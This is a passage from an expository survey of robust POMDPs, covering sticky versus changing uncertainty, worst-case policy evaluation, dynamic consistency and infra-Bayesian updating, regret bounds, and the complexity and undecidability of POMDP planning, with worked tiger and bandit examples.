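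The translation also shows why stickiness changes the problem. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature's choice affects only where the environment goes next, so the game has a finite number of states. Under static uncertainty, every later state of the game must also record nature's first choice. If p and q can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many first choices, and each leads to its own copy of the game.

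Nature's infinite number of options also makes it less obvious that a best policy exists. The planner might get as close as it likes to some value without any policy reaching it, as in Raskin and Sankur's example with no limit on the number of steps. Bovy and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a finite horizon. They first rewrite the game so that neither player observes anything along the way, and each in effect commits to a whole plan. They then replace behavioural policies with mixed ones, so that the value becomes an average weighted by each player's probabilities. The planner has finitely many deterministic policies to mix, while nature has infinitely many. A 1986 theorem by Lopez and Vercher covers such games and shows that the planner has an optimal policy and that neither player would gain by learning the other's mixed policy in advance.

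The proof covers every stickiness rule and both orders of play, and it doesn't need rectangularity. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether the game has such an equilibrium when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted.

For rectangular sets and dynamic uncertainty, nature needs only finitely many options if each set U(s, a) has finitely many corners, as it does when the set is given by a range for each probability. In the game in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026), nature chooses one of these corners at each step. To get a distribution between the corners, it draws a corner at random with suitable weights.

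This shortcut doesn't work under static uncertainty. Successive sounds tend to agree if nature tosses a coin once to choose between the two microphone wirings, but not if it sets the accuracy to 0.5.

Latha and colleagues replace rewards with logical goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding a bad state forever. They also prove the reverse translation, from games to robust POMDPs. Under their assumptions, the two kinds of problem are therefore equally hard, apart from the modest work of converting one into the other.

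### Which rules have earlier planners used?

Work on robust POMDPs often left these rules implicit. Bovy and colleagues (2024) classify six earlier methods and find only two combinations of rules. Takayuki Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), a 2018 method by Chamie and Mostafa, and a 2021 method by Nakao and colleagues let nature choose again at every step, after it sees the action. Two methods that optimise controllers, by Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), have nature choose once, before the start.

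Nakao and colleagues also assume that the planner can see nature's earlier choices. In the microphone example, this assumption makes the difference between −100 and about 106. It suits applications where the planner learns the true probabilities after each step, but not those where it sees only their effects.

Soroush Saghafian's *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (2018), the source of the sixth method, defines the problem with one unknown model that stays the same throughout, but its algorithm lets nature choose again at every step. This mismatch is safe but may be too cautious for a planner that considers only the worst case, but Saghafian's planner also gives some weight to the best case. Letting nature choose again lowers the worst case and raises the best, so the computed value could be too low or too high.

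### A list of models as a set of starting beliefs

A multi-environment POMDP is a static problem in which nature moves first by picking one model from a list. This single choice fixes every transition, observation and reward, so the set of models is not rectangular. Bovy and colleagues (2025) warn that most algorithms for robust POMDPs assume rectangular sets and dynamic uncertainty, which makes them unsuitable or too conservative for a list of models. In the endangered bird example, such an algorithm would let nature combine one expert's breeding rate with another's death rate and change experts every month, so the planner would guard against a model that no expert believes.

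Bovy and colleagues instead use the larger POMDP mentioned earlier, whose hidden state includes the index of the true model, and let nature choose the starting belief.

1. Besides the usual pairs (s, i) of a state and a model index, there are n extra starting states, one for each model.
2. In the first step, the planner has only one action and learns nothing. From the starting state for model i, the environment moves to a pair (s, i), with s drawn from that model's starting distribution.
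3. From then on, the run follows model i. Dividing the rewards by γ cancels the delay caused by the extra step.

Only the starting belief is unknown, and it can be any distribution over the n starting states. Putting probability 1 on one starting state amounts to choosing that model, and a more spread-out belief is a prior over the models. A fixed policy's value is an average over the starting states, weighted by the belief, so its lowest value always occurs at a single model. Allowing spread-out beliefs therefore doesn't change any policy's worst case.

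Conversely, if nature may choose any starting belief over certain states, we can treat each of those states as the start of a separate model. We can describe the earlier example, in which nature places the tiger behind one of two doors, either as two models that differ only in where the tiger starts or as one model with an unknown starting belief.

This game is much simpler than the general one because nature moves only once, when it chooses the starting state. Bovy and colleagues also show that any list of models can be converted into one where every model has the same transitions, or into one where every model has the same observation probabilities. An algorithm therefore needs to handle differences in only one of these two, along with differences in the rewards.

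### Testing a policy means finding nature's best reply

The planner must find nature's most damaging choice to know what a finished policy guarantees. For a short list of models, it can compute the policy's value under each one and take the lowest. This becomes impractical as the list grows. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses sets of POMDPs that are too large to run its comparison methods on in full.

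Simulating a policy against a few plausible natures can be misleading. In the example with two signals, the policy that guarantees 66 2/3 when p and q are fixed earns exactly that amount for every pair, so testing it on a thousand fixed pairs would reveal no weakness. A nature that changes q between the signals reduces its earnings to 62 2/3.

Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, found that a planner can compute an optimal policy for some robust POMDPs by considering only a limited class of natures. Success on these problems as benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a more capable nature. Krale and colleagues built three benchmarks that a planner can solve only by considering a rich class of natures. In their experiments, methods that assumed a naive nature failed on all three.

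Krale and colleagues also evaluate a fixed policy by solving an equivalent MDP. Once the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left to make. If nature may choose again at each step and sees both the hidden state and the planner's memory, those two together form the state of an ordinary MDP in which nature minimizes the planner's reward. Solving it gives the policy's guarantee but doesn't show whether another policy could do better, so they adapt two known upper bounds for POMDPs to the robust case. The policy is suboptimal by at most the gap between its guarantee and the upper bound.

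The static version is harder to check. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* tests how wrong the observation probabilities can be before a policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. Permitting a larger error never raises the worst-case value, so the method can search for the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. It applies to finite-state controllers, which are policies whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in.

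If the errors may change over time, nature needs to consider only the controller's current memory state, and the test takes polynomial time. If they must stay the same, an error that does the most damage in one memory state may help the planner in another, so nature has to weigh all the memory states together, and the method for this case can take exponential time. For the drone, checking a policy against changing wind would be easier than checking it against a dented blade.

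A planner can also use nature's replies to improve a policy. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) alternates between finding a model on which the current controller does badly and computing a new controller for that model. In one of its test problems, a pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. In others, a robot on a grid moves further than intended with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Each new controller may have a different weakness, so the method must search for nature's best reply again in every round.

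## Does a worst-case plan stay best as observations arrive?

Planners rarely compute a whole policy before the first step. BA-POMCP, for example, searches for one action, takes it, and searches again from the longer history. Replanning does no harm when the planner has a prior over models, because the plan it finds with the updated belief was also best from the start. But when the planner maximises its worst-case value, replanning can change the original plan and lower the worst-case value it guarantees, even when every calculation is exact.

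### Replanning after one sound

Consider a planner that receives one observation z and then acts. With a prior μ over models, the value of its policy π is

the sum over z of [ the sum over i of μ(i) · Pᵢ(z) · Vᵢ(π, z) ]

Here Pᵢ(z) is the probability of z in model i, and Vᵢ(π, z) is the expected reward in model i from what π does after z. Each bracket depends only on the part of the policy that follows one observation, so the planner can maximise each bracket separately, before or after it sees z. Bayes' rule divides the bracket by the total probability of z, which doesn't change the best action.

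In the tiger example with uneven hearing, the planner listens once and has no prior over the tiger's location. It hears correctly with probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.60 if it is on the right. Its best plan opens the left door after "right". After "left", it opens the right door with probability 0.8 and the left door otherwise. This plan avoids the tiger with probability 0.68 whichever side it is on. If the planner drops the plan after hearing the sound and recomputes its last decision, the result depends on what it has kept from before the sound.

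| What the planner uses after the sound | Chance of opening the right door after "left" | Chance of opening the right door after "right" | Worst-case probability of avoiding the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Only the list of cases still possible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The list, and how likely the sound was in each case | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.392 |
| Both of these, and what the plan earns in each case after the other sound | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 |

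In the second row, the tiger could still be in either position after either sound. A planner that knows nothing else can do no better than toss a fair coin, so listening did not help.

In the third row, the planner tries to fix this by weighting each score by the probability of what it heard. After "left", it multiplies its score by 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and by 0.40 if it is on the right. If it opens the right door with probability q, the two scores are 0.85q and 0.40(1 − q). The lower score is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.32. After "right", the weights are 0.15 and 0.60, and the same calculation gives q = 0.8. The planner therefore usually opens the door that the sound came from. Its worst-case probability of opening the safe door falls to 0.85 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.392, which is lower than if it flipped a coin without listening. Maximizing the lower score protects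 the case with the smaller weight, so evidence against a case makes the planner guard against it more.

The calculation so far leaves out what the plan earns after the other sound. After "right" the original plan always opens the left door, which adds 0 if the tiger is on the left and 0.60 if it is on the right. The scores after "left" then become 0.85q if the tiger is on the left and 0.40(1 − q) + 0.60 if it is on the right. Both equal 0.68 at q = 0.8, so the planner recovers its original plan.

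The formula for the worst case shows why it needs this item:

the minimum over i of [ the sum over z of Pᵢ(z) · Vᵢ(π, z) ]

The minimum is outside the sum. Each model's score is the sum of the policy's rewards after every observation, so a high reward after one sound can offset a low reward after another. Moving the minimum inside the sum gives the rule in the third row of the table.

### Judging one part of a policy

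The fourth row gives back the original plan only because the planner already had it. Suppose its plan had been to toss a fair coin after either sound. That plan earns 0.075 after "right" if the tiger is on the left and 0.30 if it is on the right. The scores after "left" are then 0.85q + 0.075 and 0.40(1 − q) + 0.30. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.50. The same calculation after "right" also gives 0.5, so each half of the plan is best given the other, but the whole plan guarantees only 0.50. To reach 0.68, the planner has to change both halves together.

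A planner with a prior can't get stuck like this, because it can improve each half without considering the other. A worst-case planner has to choose the function from histories to action distributions as a whole, because it can't evaluate one part without the rest.

A reasonable objection to sticking with the original plan is that once the planner has heard "left", it has no reason to care how it would have done after "right". The plan now gives it only a 0.2 chance of escape if the tiger is on the right, while a fair coin would give 0.5. One reply is that the guarantee of 0.68 belongs only to planners that follow the plan. If the tiger is on the left, a planner that switches to a fair coin after "left", and still opens the left door after "right", escapes with probability 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. If it can foresee the switch, it never had the 0.68 guarantee. This reply gives the planner a reason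 to commit to the plan before hearing the sound, but it is less persuasive to a planner that has already heard "left", will never face the problem again and cares only about the worst case from then on.

### Enlarging the set until the two views agree

Economists call the missing property *dynamic consistency*. It requires that if two plans agree up to now, and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next observation, then it is also at least as good now. The tiger planner violates this because it prefers the original plan before the sound but, when it recalculates afterward, prefers the coin whichever sound it hears.

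In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) study a planner that, after every history, maximises its lowest expected utility over a set of priors and ignores branches that can no longer occur. They prove that this planner is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the planner updates each prior in it separately by Bayes' rule. This parallels the well-known result that a planner with a single prior is dynamically consistent if and only if it uses Bayes' rule.

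Earlier, rectangularity meant that nature could choose separately for each state and action. Here it means that if we take the probabilities of the next observation from one prior in the set, and the probabilities of what follows each observation from any others, the result is also in the set. Epstein and Schneider describe this as requiring the set to be "suitably large".

In the tiger problem, this means allowing any probability of hearing "left" between 0.40 and 0.85, together with any position of the tiger after each sound. The enlarged set includes a model in which the tiger is always on the side opposite the sound. The best guarantee is then 0.50. Replanning after the sound changes nothing, because listening had no value in the original plan.

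The enlargement can also discard information the planner had. Epstein and Schneider illustrate rectangular sets with an urn that holds balls of three colours, where the planner first learns whether the ball drawn is green. Suppose it knows only that exactly a third of the balls are red. Then green has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and red has a probability between 1/3 and 1 once green is ruled out. A rectangular set must contain every combination of these, so the initial probability of red, which was known to be 1/3, now ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1.

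Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the set of priors as the opinions of a group of experts. They add experts until the opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original ones. For the endangered bird, the added experts would hold the mixed models that none of the original experts believes. Unless the rates really can vary independently, the larger set makes the planner consistent but overly cautious.

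### Two numbers for each case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, keeps the original set and changes the updating instead. It attaches two numbers to each case. The *scale* records how likely the observations so far were in that case, and the *offset* records what the plan earns in that case on the branches the observations have ruled out. These two numbers restored the plan in the fourth row of the table.

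Before the sound, both positions of the tiger have scale 1 and offset 0. After the sound "left", a tiger on the left has scale 0.85 and offset 0, and a tiger on the right has scale 0.40 and offset 0.60. For each position, the planner multiplies the expected reward from here on by the scale and adds the offset, then takes the smaller result.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the rule in a form that works for any number of steps. A case is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is the scale and b is the offset. Such a pair is an *affine measure*. The function L is 1 on histories that agree with the new observation and 0 on all others, and g is the total reward of a history. The update is

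(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part deletes the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling what remains. The second part adds the expected reward on the deleted histories to the offset. The planner then shifts and rescales all the cases by the same amounts, so that a reward of 0 for certain is worth 0 and a reward of 1 for certain is worth 1. In the tiger example it divides everything by 0.85, which changes the guarantee from 0.68 to 0.80 but not the best action.

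If the set contains a single case, the offset is the same whatever the planner does next, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel combined it with the theory of learning over many steps.

An offset depends on the rewards and on what the planner intended to do in situations that never arose, whereas a Bayesian's belief depends only on the model and the evidence. Two planners with different rewards can therefore start from the same set, hear the same sound and end up with different offsets. Epstein and Schneider's assumption that the planner ignores impossible branches rules out this dependence on situations that never arose. So a planner whose set isn't rectangular has to either give up consistency or keep track of what might have happened.

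### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A planner may want sets of distributions even when it is willing to use a prior, because the true environment may be missing from its list of models. Learning theorists call this situation *non-realizable*. The planner that considered only 85% and 65% accuracy became almost certain of 65% when its microphone was wired backwards, and it kept opening the door with the tiger. Adding more models helps only up to a point. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that no agent can include every environment in its prior. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that any exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for the agent to compute with.

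A hypothesis can instead be true but incomplete. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well. For the behaviour of the people around it, the robot has only a set of possible distributions, and that behaviour may depend on the robot's earlier actions.

The simplest incomplete hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. If all we know about an urn of red and black balls is that at most a quarter are red, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of at most 0.25. Requiring convexity doesn't affect the worst case, because adding mixtures of distributions doesn't change the minimum expected value.

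When the planner acts, the distribution over histories also depends on its policy. A hypothesis is then a *law* Λ, which assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories. To build a law from a set of environments, we take the distribution that π produces in each environment and add all mixtures of these distributions. The value of π under the law is its lowest expected reward over Λ(π). In the tiger example, Λ(π) contains two distributions over sounds and doors, one for each position of the tiger, and all their mixtures.

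A *supra-POMDP* describes a law step by step. It is a POMDP in which the starting belief comes from a credal set, and each state and action leads to a credal set of distributions over the next state. Nature picks from these sets at every step, and its choices may depend on the whole history. In the previous section's terms, a supra-POMDP is a robust POMDP with a rectangular uncertainty set and dynamic uncertainty.

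The hidden states allow this to cover a dented blade or a fixed wiring, despite how restrictive it sounds. Any law that comes from a set of environments has an equivalent supra-POMDP, built in the same way as for a list of models. Nature chooses only the starting belief, which is now a distribution over the allowed environments. Each hidden state also includes the history so far, because an environment's probabilities may depend on it. The resulting state space is usually infinite.

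Credal sets also let a modeller merge states without introducing errors. Suppose conservationists decide each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. The probability that the population dies out within a year is 0.06 with protection. Without protection, it depends on how well the forest areas connect, and is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes over time. A model with only the states "extinct" and "surviving" can leave it out and use the range from 0.08 to 0.2 for the yearly probability of extinction without protection. An unprotected population then survives ten years with probability at least 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, however connectivity changes within those limits. The same bound holds in the full model, which the planner doesn't need to write down.

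### Is the coin part of the world?

Infra-Bayesian planners can also use a prior over several laws. The value of a policy is then the average of its worst-case values under each law, weighted by the prior. Nature chooses within a law but cannot choose which law applies.

The theory usually allows only deterministic policies and treats the random number generator as part of the environment. To randomise, the planner takes the action "toss a coin with weight 0.8" and observes the result. The hypothesis must then cover the coin too. If it specifies that the coin's result is independent of the tiger's position, the planner gets the 0.68. If it allows any coin behaviour, including a coin that always lands on the wrong side, the planner can guarantee only 0.60, the value of the best deterministic policy. The earlier condition that nature can't see the coin land thus becomes part of the hypothesis.

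### Learning which hypothesis holds

A planner that considers several laws has to learn which of them hold. Appel and Kosoy study a learner that makes a sequence of T decisions. Each hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and before each outcome nature may choose any distribution from the set, based on everything that has happened so far. The learner's *regret* under M is T times the best worst-case value under M, minus its expected total reward. In a tiger problem repeated 1,000 times, a learner that didn't know how well it hears would measure its regret against 680 escapes.

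This benchmark is weak, since it compares the learner with a planner that knows the hypothesis but not nature's choices. Appel and Kosoy chose it because in some robust MDPs, a learner that had to match the best action in hindsight would have regret that grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner can still benefit from a mild environment. Several incomplete hypotheses may be true at once, and a learner with low regret under all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

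Their learner forecasts what will happen after each action by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a program that bets on its behalf, and the market sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the odds keep straying outside what a true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis's bettor keeps winning. No bettor can win more than the total wealth, so the odds can't stray often. One extra bettor wins whenever the market overestimates the reward. The learner then picks its action at random, with probabilities that balance expected regret against the information it will gain.

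For robust MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows as √T over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. This result assumes the planner can see the state. The general framework also covers hidden states, because a "decision" can be a whole policy for an episode and an "outcome" can be everything the planner observes during it, but the concrete bounds don't cover that case.

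Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve √T for robust MDPs. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast one for a much simpler class of problems without states. The learner repeatedly picks a point in one ball and observes an outcome in another. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations on the average outcome, and nature may choose any distribution whose average satisfies them.

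The learner doesn't know the equations. It keeps an ellipsoid around the combinations of action and average outcome seen so far, and plays the action with the best worst-case reward, discounting outcomes only slightly inside the ellipsoid and more the farther outside they are. It repeats that action until the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It can do this only about log T times. A first version, which repeated each action for a fixed length of time, had regret of order T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to √T, which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors.

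Small changes to the problem make it intractable. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it becomes NP-hard if the outcomes come from a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional analogue) instead of a ball, or if the actions come from a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. In these cases even planning is NP-hard, so a planner that already knows the true hypothesis has no known fast way to find the action with the best guarantee. In another of their examples, planning is easy but learning is still hard. The √T bounds therefore show how much experience a learner needs, but little about whether it could process that experience in time.

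### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one decision to the next. Its belief is a set of affine measures. The set is generally infinite, but the program can store it as a finite list of corners, because only corners can determine the minimum and the update creates no new ones. At each step the program computes the worst-case value of each policy on a grid of candidates, follows the best one and updates the list. With a single affine measure, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

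In one experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step, so past payouts don't help predict future ones. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an expected payout of at least 0.4 per step. It loses at most 0.3 per step relative to the better machine, while an agent that always plays the first can lose 0.5. The experiment compared it with Bayesian agents certain of one extreme combination of the two probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

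Another experiment is a better test because the agent can learn from what it observes. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, playing the better machine also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over the payout probabilities but only a set of possibilities for whether the world is safe or risky.

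| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it gives up nearly all of the better machine's extra reward. It can't discover that the world is safe without playing the machine it avoids, much as the planner that listens forever never learns how its microphone is wired. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how likely risky worlds are, and the agent is designed to work without that probability.

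The third experiment is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which the environment responds to the policy itself. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. If it takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects this with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is therefore

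10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p

The average payoff rises with p when the accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. The agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which was the better choice in each case.

Newcomb's problem is another case where judging part of a policy by itself goes wrong. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both earns $1 more whatever they contain, so a planner that reconsiders then takes both. The agent avoids this by scoring whole policies. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any planner that scored whole policies with the correct formula would have made the same choice.

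Kosoy and Appel's theory can also represent a perfect predictor using only environments that react to actions. There is one environment for each possible prediction, and the modeller adds a rule that gives the agent infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction. Nature minimises the reward, so it never chooses a wrong prediction. Taking one box is worth min(10, ∞) = 10 and taking both is worth min(∞, 1) = 1, so the agent takes one box.

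The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and planning over several steps with a set of models remains future work. It therefore hasn't yet been applied to a task like the tiger problem, where the offset determines whether the agent keeps to its plan. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Objections to the set

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an early sceptical review of the learning theory, called the general guarantees its writer could prove "pretty weak" but considered it plausible that the theory was a step in the right direction. The √T bounds for particular classes of problems address part of this criticism. Other objections concern the sets themselves.

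As noted earlier, a model with tigers behind both doors leaves a worst-case planner indifferent between all policies. An infra-Bayesian can put that model in a separate hypothesis with a small weight, say 0.05, and give the usual pair of cases the remaining 0.95. The value of a policy is then 0.95 times its guarantee in the usual cases plus 0.05 × 0, so the planner again chooses the plan that guarantees 0.68. Even if opening the left door gave a 10% chance of escape under the two-tiger hypothesis, this would add at most 0.005 to a policy's value, too little to change the plan.

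The remedy uses a prior over hypotheses, but the planner turned to worst cases because it had no defensible prior. The weights 0.95 and 0.05 are therefore as arbitrary as any others. A planner that learns over many rounds doesn't need them, because Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class, not just on average.

Deciding which distributions belong in a set is also hard. In the experiment with changing payouts, the agent always plays the second machine because its range starts at 0.4 and the first machine's starts at 0.3. If we raised the lower end of the first range to 0.41, the agent would always play the first machine. Its choice depends entirely on the lower ends of the ranges, which are often the numbers we know least about.

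One answer is to include both wide and narrow sets as separate hypotheses. The learner can act on a narrow set for a while and abandon it if the rewards fall below what that set guarantees. If the narrow set is correct, the learner gets the higher reward, and if not, it loses only the reward lost during the trial. This works for payouts between 0 and 1, but in the experiment with the trap, one trial of the better machine can lose 1,000.

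## How hard is it to compute an optimal policy?

Even a planner that knows the model exactly may take too long to find its best policy. The most direct method is to list every deterministic policy, compute the value of each and keep the best. In the tiger problem, a deterministic policy chooses one of three actions after each possible sequence of sounds, so the list grows very quickly with the horizon.

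| Horizon | Choices in one policy | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |

With |A| actions, |Z| observations (at least two) and horizon H, there are |A|^((|Z|^H − 1)/(|Z| − 1)) deterministic policies. For ten steps of the tiger problem, this number has 489 digits.

A problem can have a very large number of candidate policies and still be easy to solve. An MDP with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign an action to each state at each step. A planner can find the best one with about 3,000 multiplications by using the Bellman equation, because it computes the value of each state at each step once and reuses it. How hard POMDPs are to solve depends on whether they have a similar shortcut.

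### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them as the input gets longer. For planning, the question is whether some policy has a value of at least λ.

A question is in P if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, to prove that the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y) can be true, we only need to state values that make it true, such as x true and y false.

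A question is in PSPACE if an algorithm can answer it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is true when some of its variables are marked "for all" and others "there exists". One such formula says that for all x, there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true. It holds, because y can always be the opposite of x. With 25 variables of each kind in alternation, a proof that gives a working choice of the y's for every setting of the x's would have to cover 2²⁵, or about 34 million, cases. An algorithm can go through the cases one at a time and reuse the same memory.

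P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved that even P and PSPACE differ. A problem is *hard* for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

### One known model with hidden states

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for an MDP is in P. They also proved that planning for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the planner receives no observations.

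The POMDP problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can work through the tree of histories depth first. To find the value of a history, it tries each action and, for each observation that might follow, finds the value of the longer history in the same way. Over 20 steps of the tiger problem, it would visit about 600 trillion histories of length 19, but at any moment it would store only the beliefs on the path to the current history, of which there are at most 20.

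We show that the problem is PSPACE-hard by turning a formula with "for all" and "there is" quantifiers into a POMDP. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, like the two clauses in the example above. Bovy and colleagues (2026) outline the construction.

1. The environment draws one clause at random and hides it from the planner.
2. The variables come up in order. The planner chooses the value of each "there is" variable. For each "for all" variable, the environment tosses a fair coin and shows the planner the result.
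3. The hidden state records which clause the environment drew and whether any value so far has made that clause true.
4. At the end, the planner loses 1 if the clause is still false. There are no other rewards.

In the example, the environment tosses a coin for x, and the planner sees the result and sets y to the opposite. Both clauses are then true, so the value is 0. If we swap the order and ask whether there is a y that works for all x, the planner has to choose y first. If it sets y to true, the second clause fails whenever x is true, so the planner loses 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Setting y to false gives the same expected loss because of the first clause.

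In general, the value is 0 if the quantified formula is true and negative if it is false. The planner can't base its choices on the hidden clause, so it can avoid every loss only by satisfying all the clauses for every sequence of coin tosses. The POMDP stays small, with about 200 × 50 × 2 = 20,000 states for 50 variables and 200 clauses. So an algorithm that could quickly tell whether a POMDP's value is 0 would quickly decide these formulas, and therefore every problem in PSPACE.

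The result depends on how the input states the horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis write it in unary, so a horizon of a million adds a million symbols to the input, compared with seven in decimal. With decimal input, an algorithm whose memory is polynomial in the input's length could no longer store a path of a million steps. Brice and colleagues know of no exact complexity classification for horizons in compact notation such as decimal.

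Computing in advance doesn't seem to help either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that, in general, even unlimited preparation most likely can't produce a program that acts optimally using polynomial time and memory at each step. Their hardness result for planning allows policies of any size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) places the search for the best small policy in a different class, between NP and PSPACE.

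### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every POMDP, however much time and memory it has. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* from a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols and moves at random between a fixed number of states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The question in Rote (2024), *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*, is whether any string makes the automaton accept with a probability above a given threshold. If we read the symbols as actions, a string is a plan for a planner that observes nothing.

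Even with finitely many hidden states, the belief can store an unlimited amount of information. Suppose there are two hidden states, and x is the probability of being in the first one. Action 0 changes x to x/2, and action 1 changes it to x/2 + 1/2, so each action adds its own digit just after the point in the binary form of x. If x starts at 0, the actions 1, 1, 0 take it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which lists the actions in reverse order.

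This lets a POMDP encode a puzzle that the mathematician Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The input is a set of dominoes, each with one word on top and one on the bottom, and the question is whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top as along the bottom. For example, a domino with 0 over 01 followed by a domino with 10 over 0 gives 010 on both lines. In the POMDP, each action adds a domino. One hidden process stores the top line as a probability a, and another stores the bottom line as a probability b. Using independent copies of these processes, the environment can make the planner's final chance of success equal to

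1/2 − (a − b)²/4

This equals 1/2 if the lines match and is lower otherwise. (A full proof uses digits that distinguish words such as 1 and 01, and requires at least one domino.) An algorithm that could always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 1/2 would therefore solve Post's puzzle, which no algorithm can do. The question is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with seven states and five symbols, where only the starting distribution varies.

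Madani and colleagues extend the result to total reward with and without discounting, average reward per step, and the goal of never entering a bad state.

### Discounting makes approximation possible

With discounting, an algorithm can still come as close to the optimal value as we like, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. All the rewards after step H together add at most

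0.95^H / (1 − 0.95) = 20 × 0.95^H

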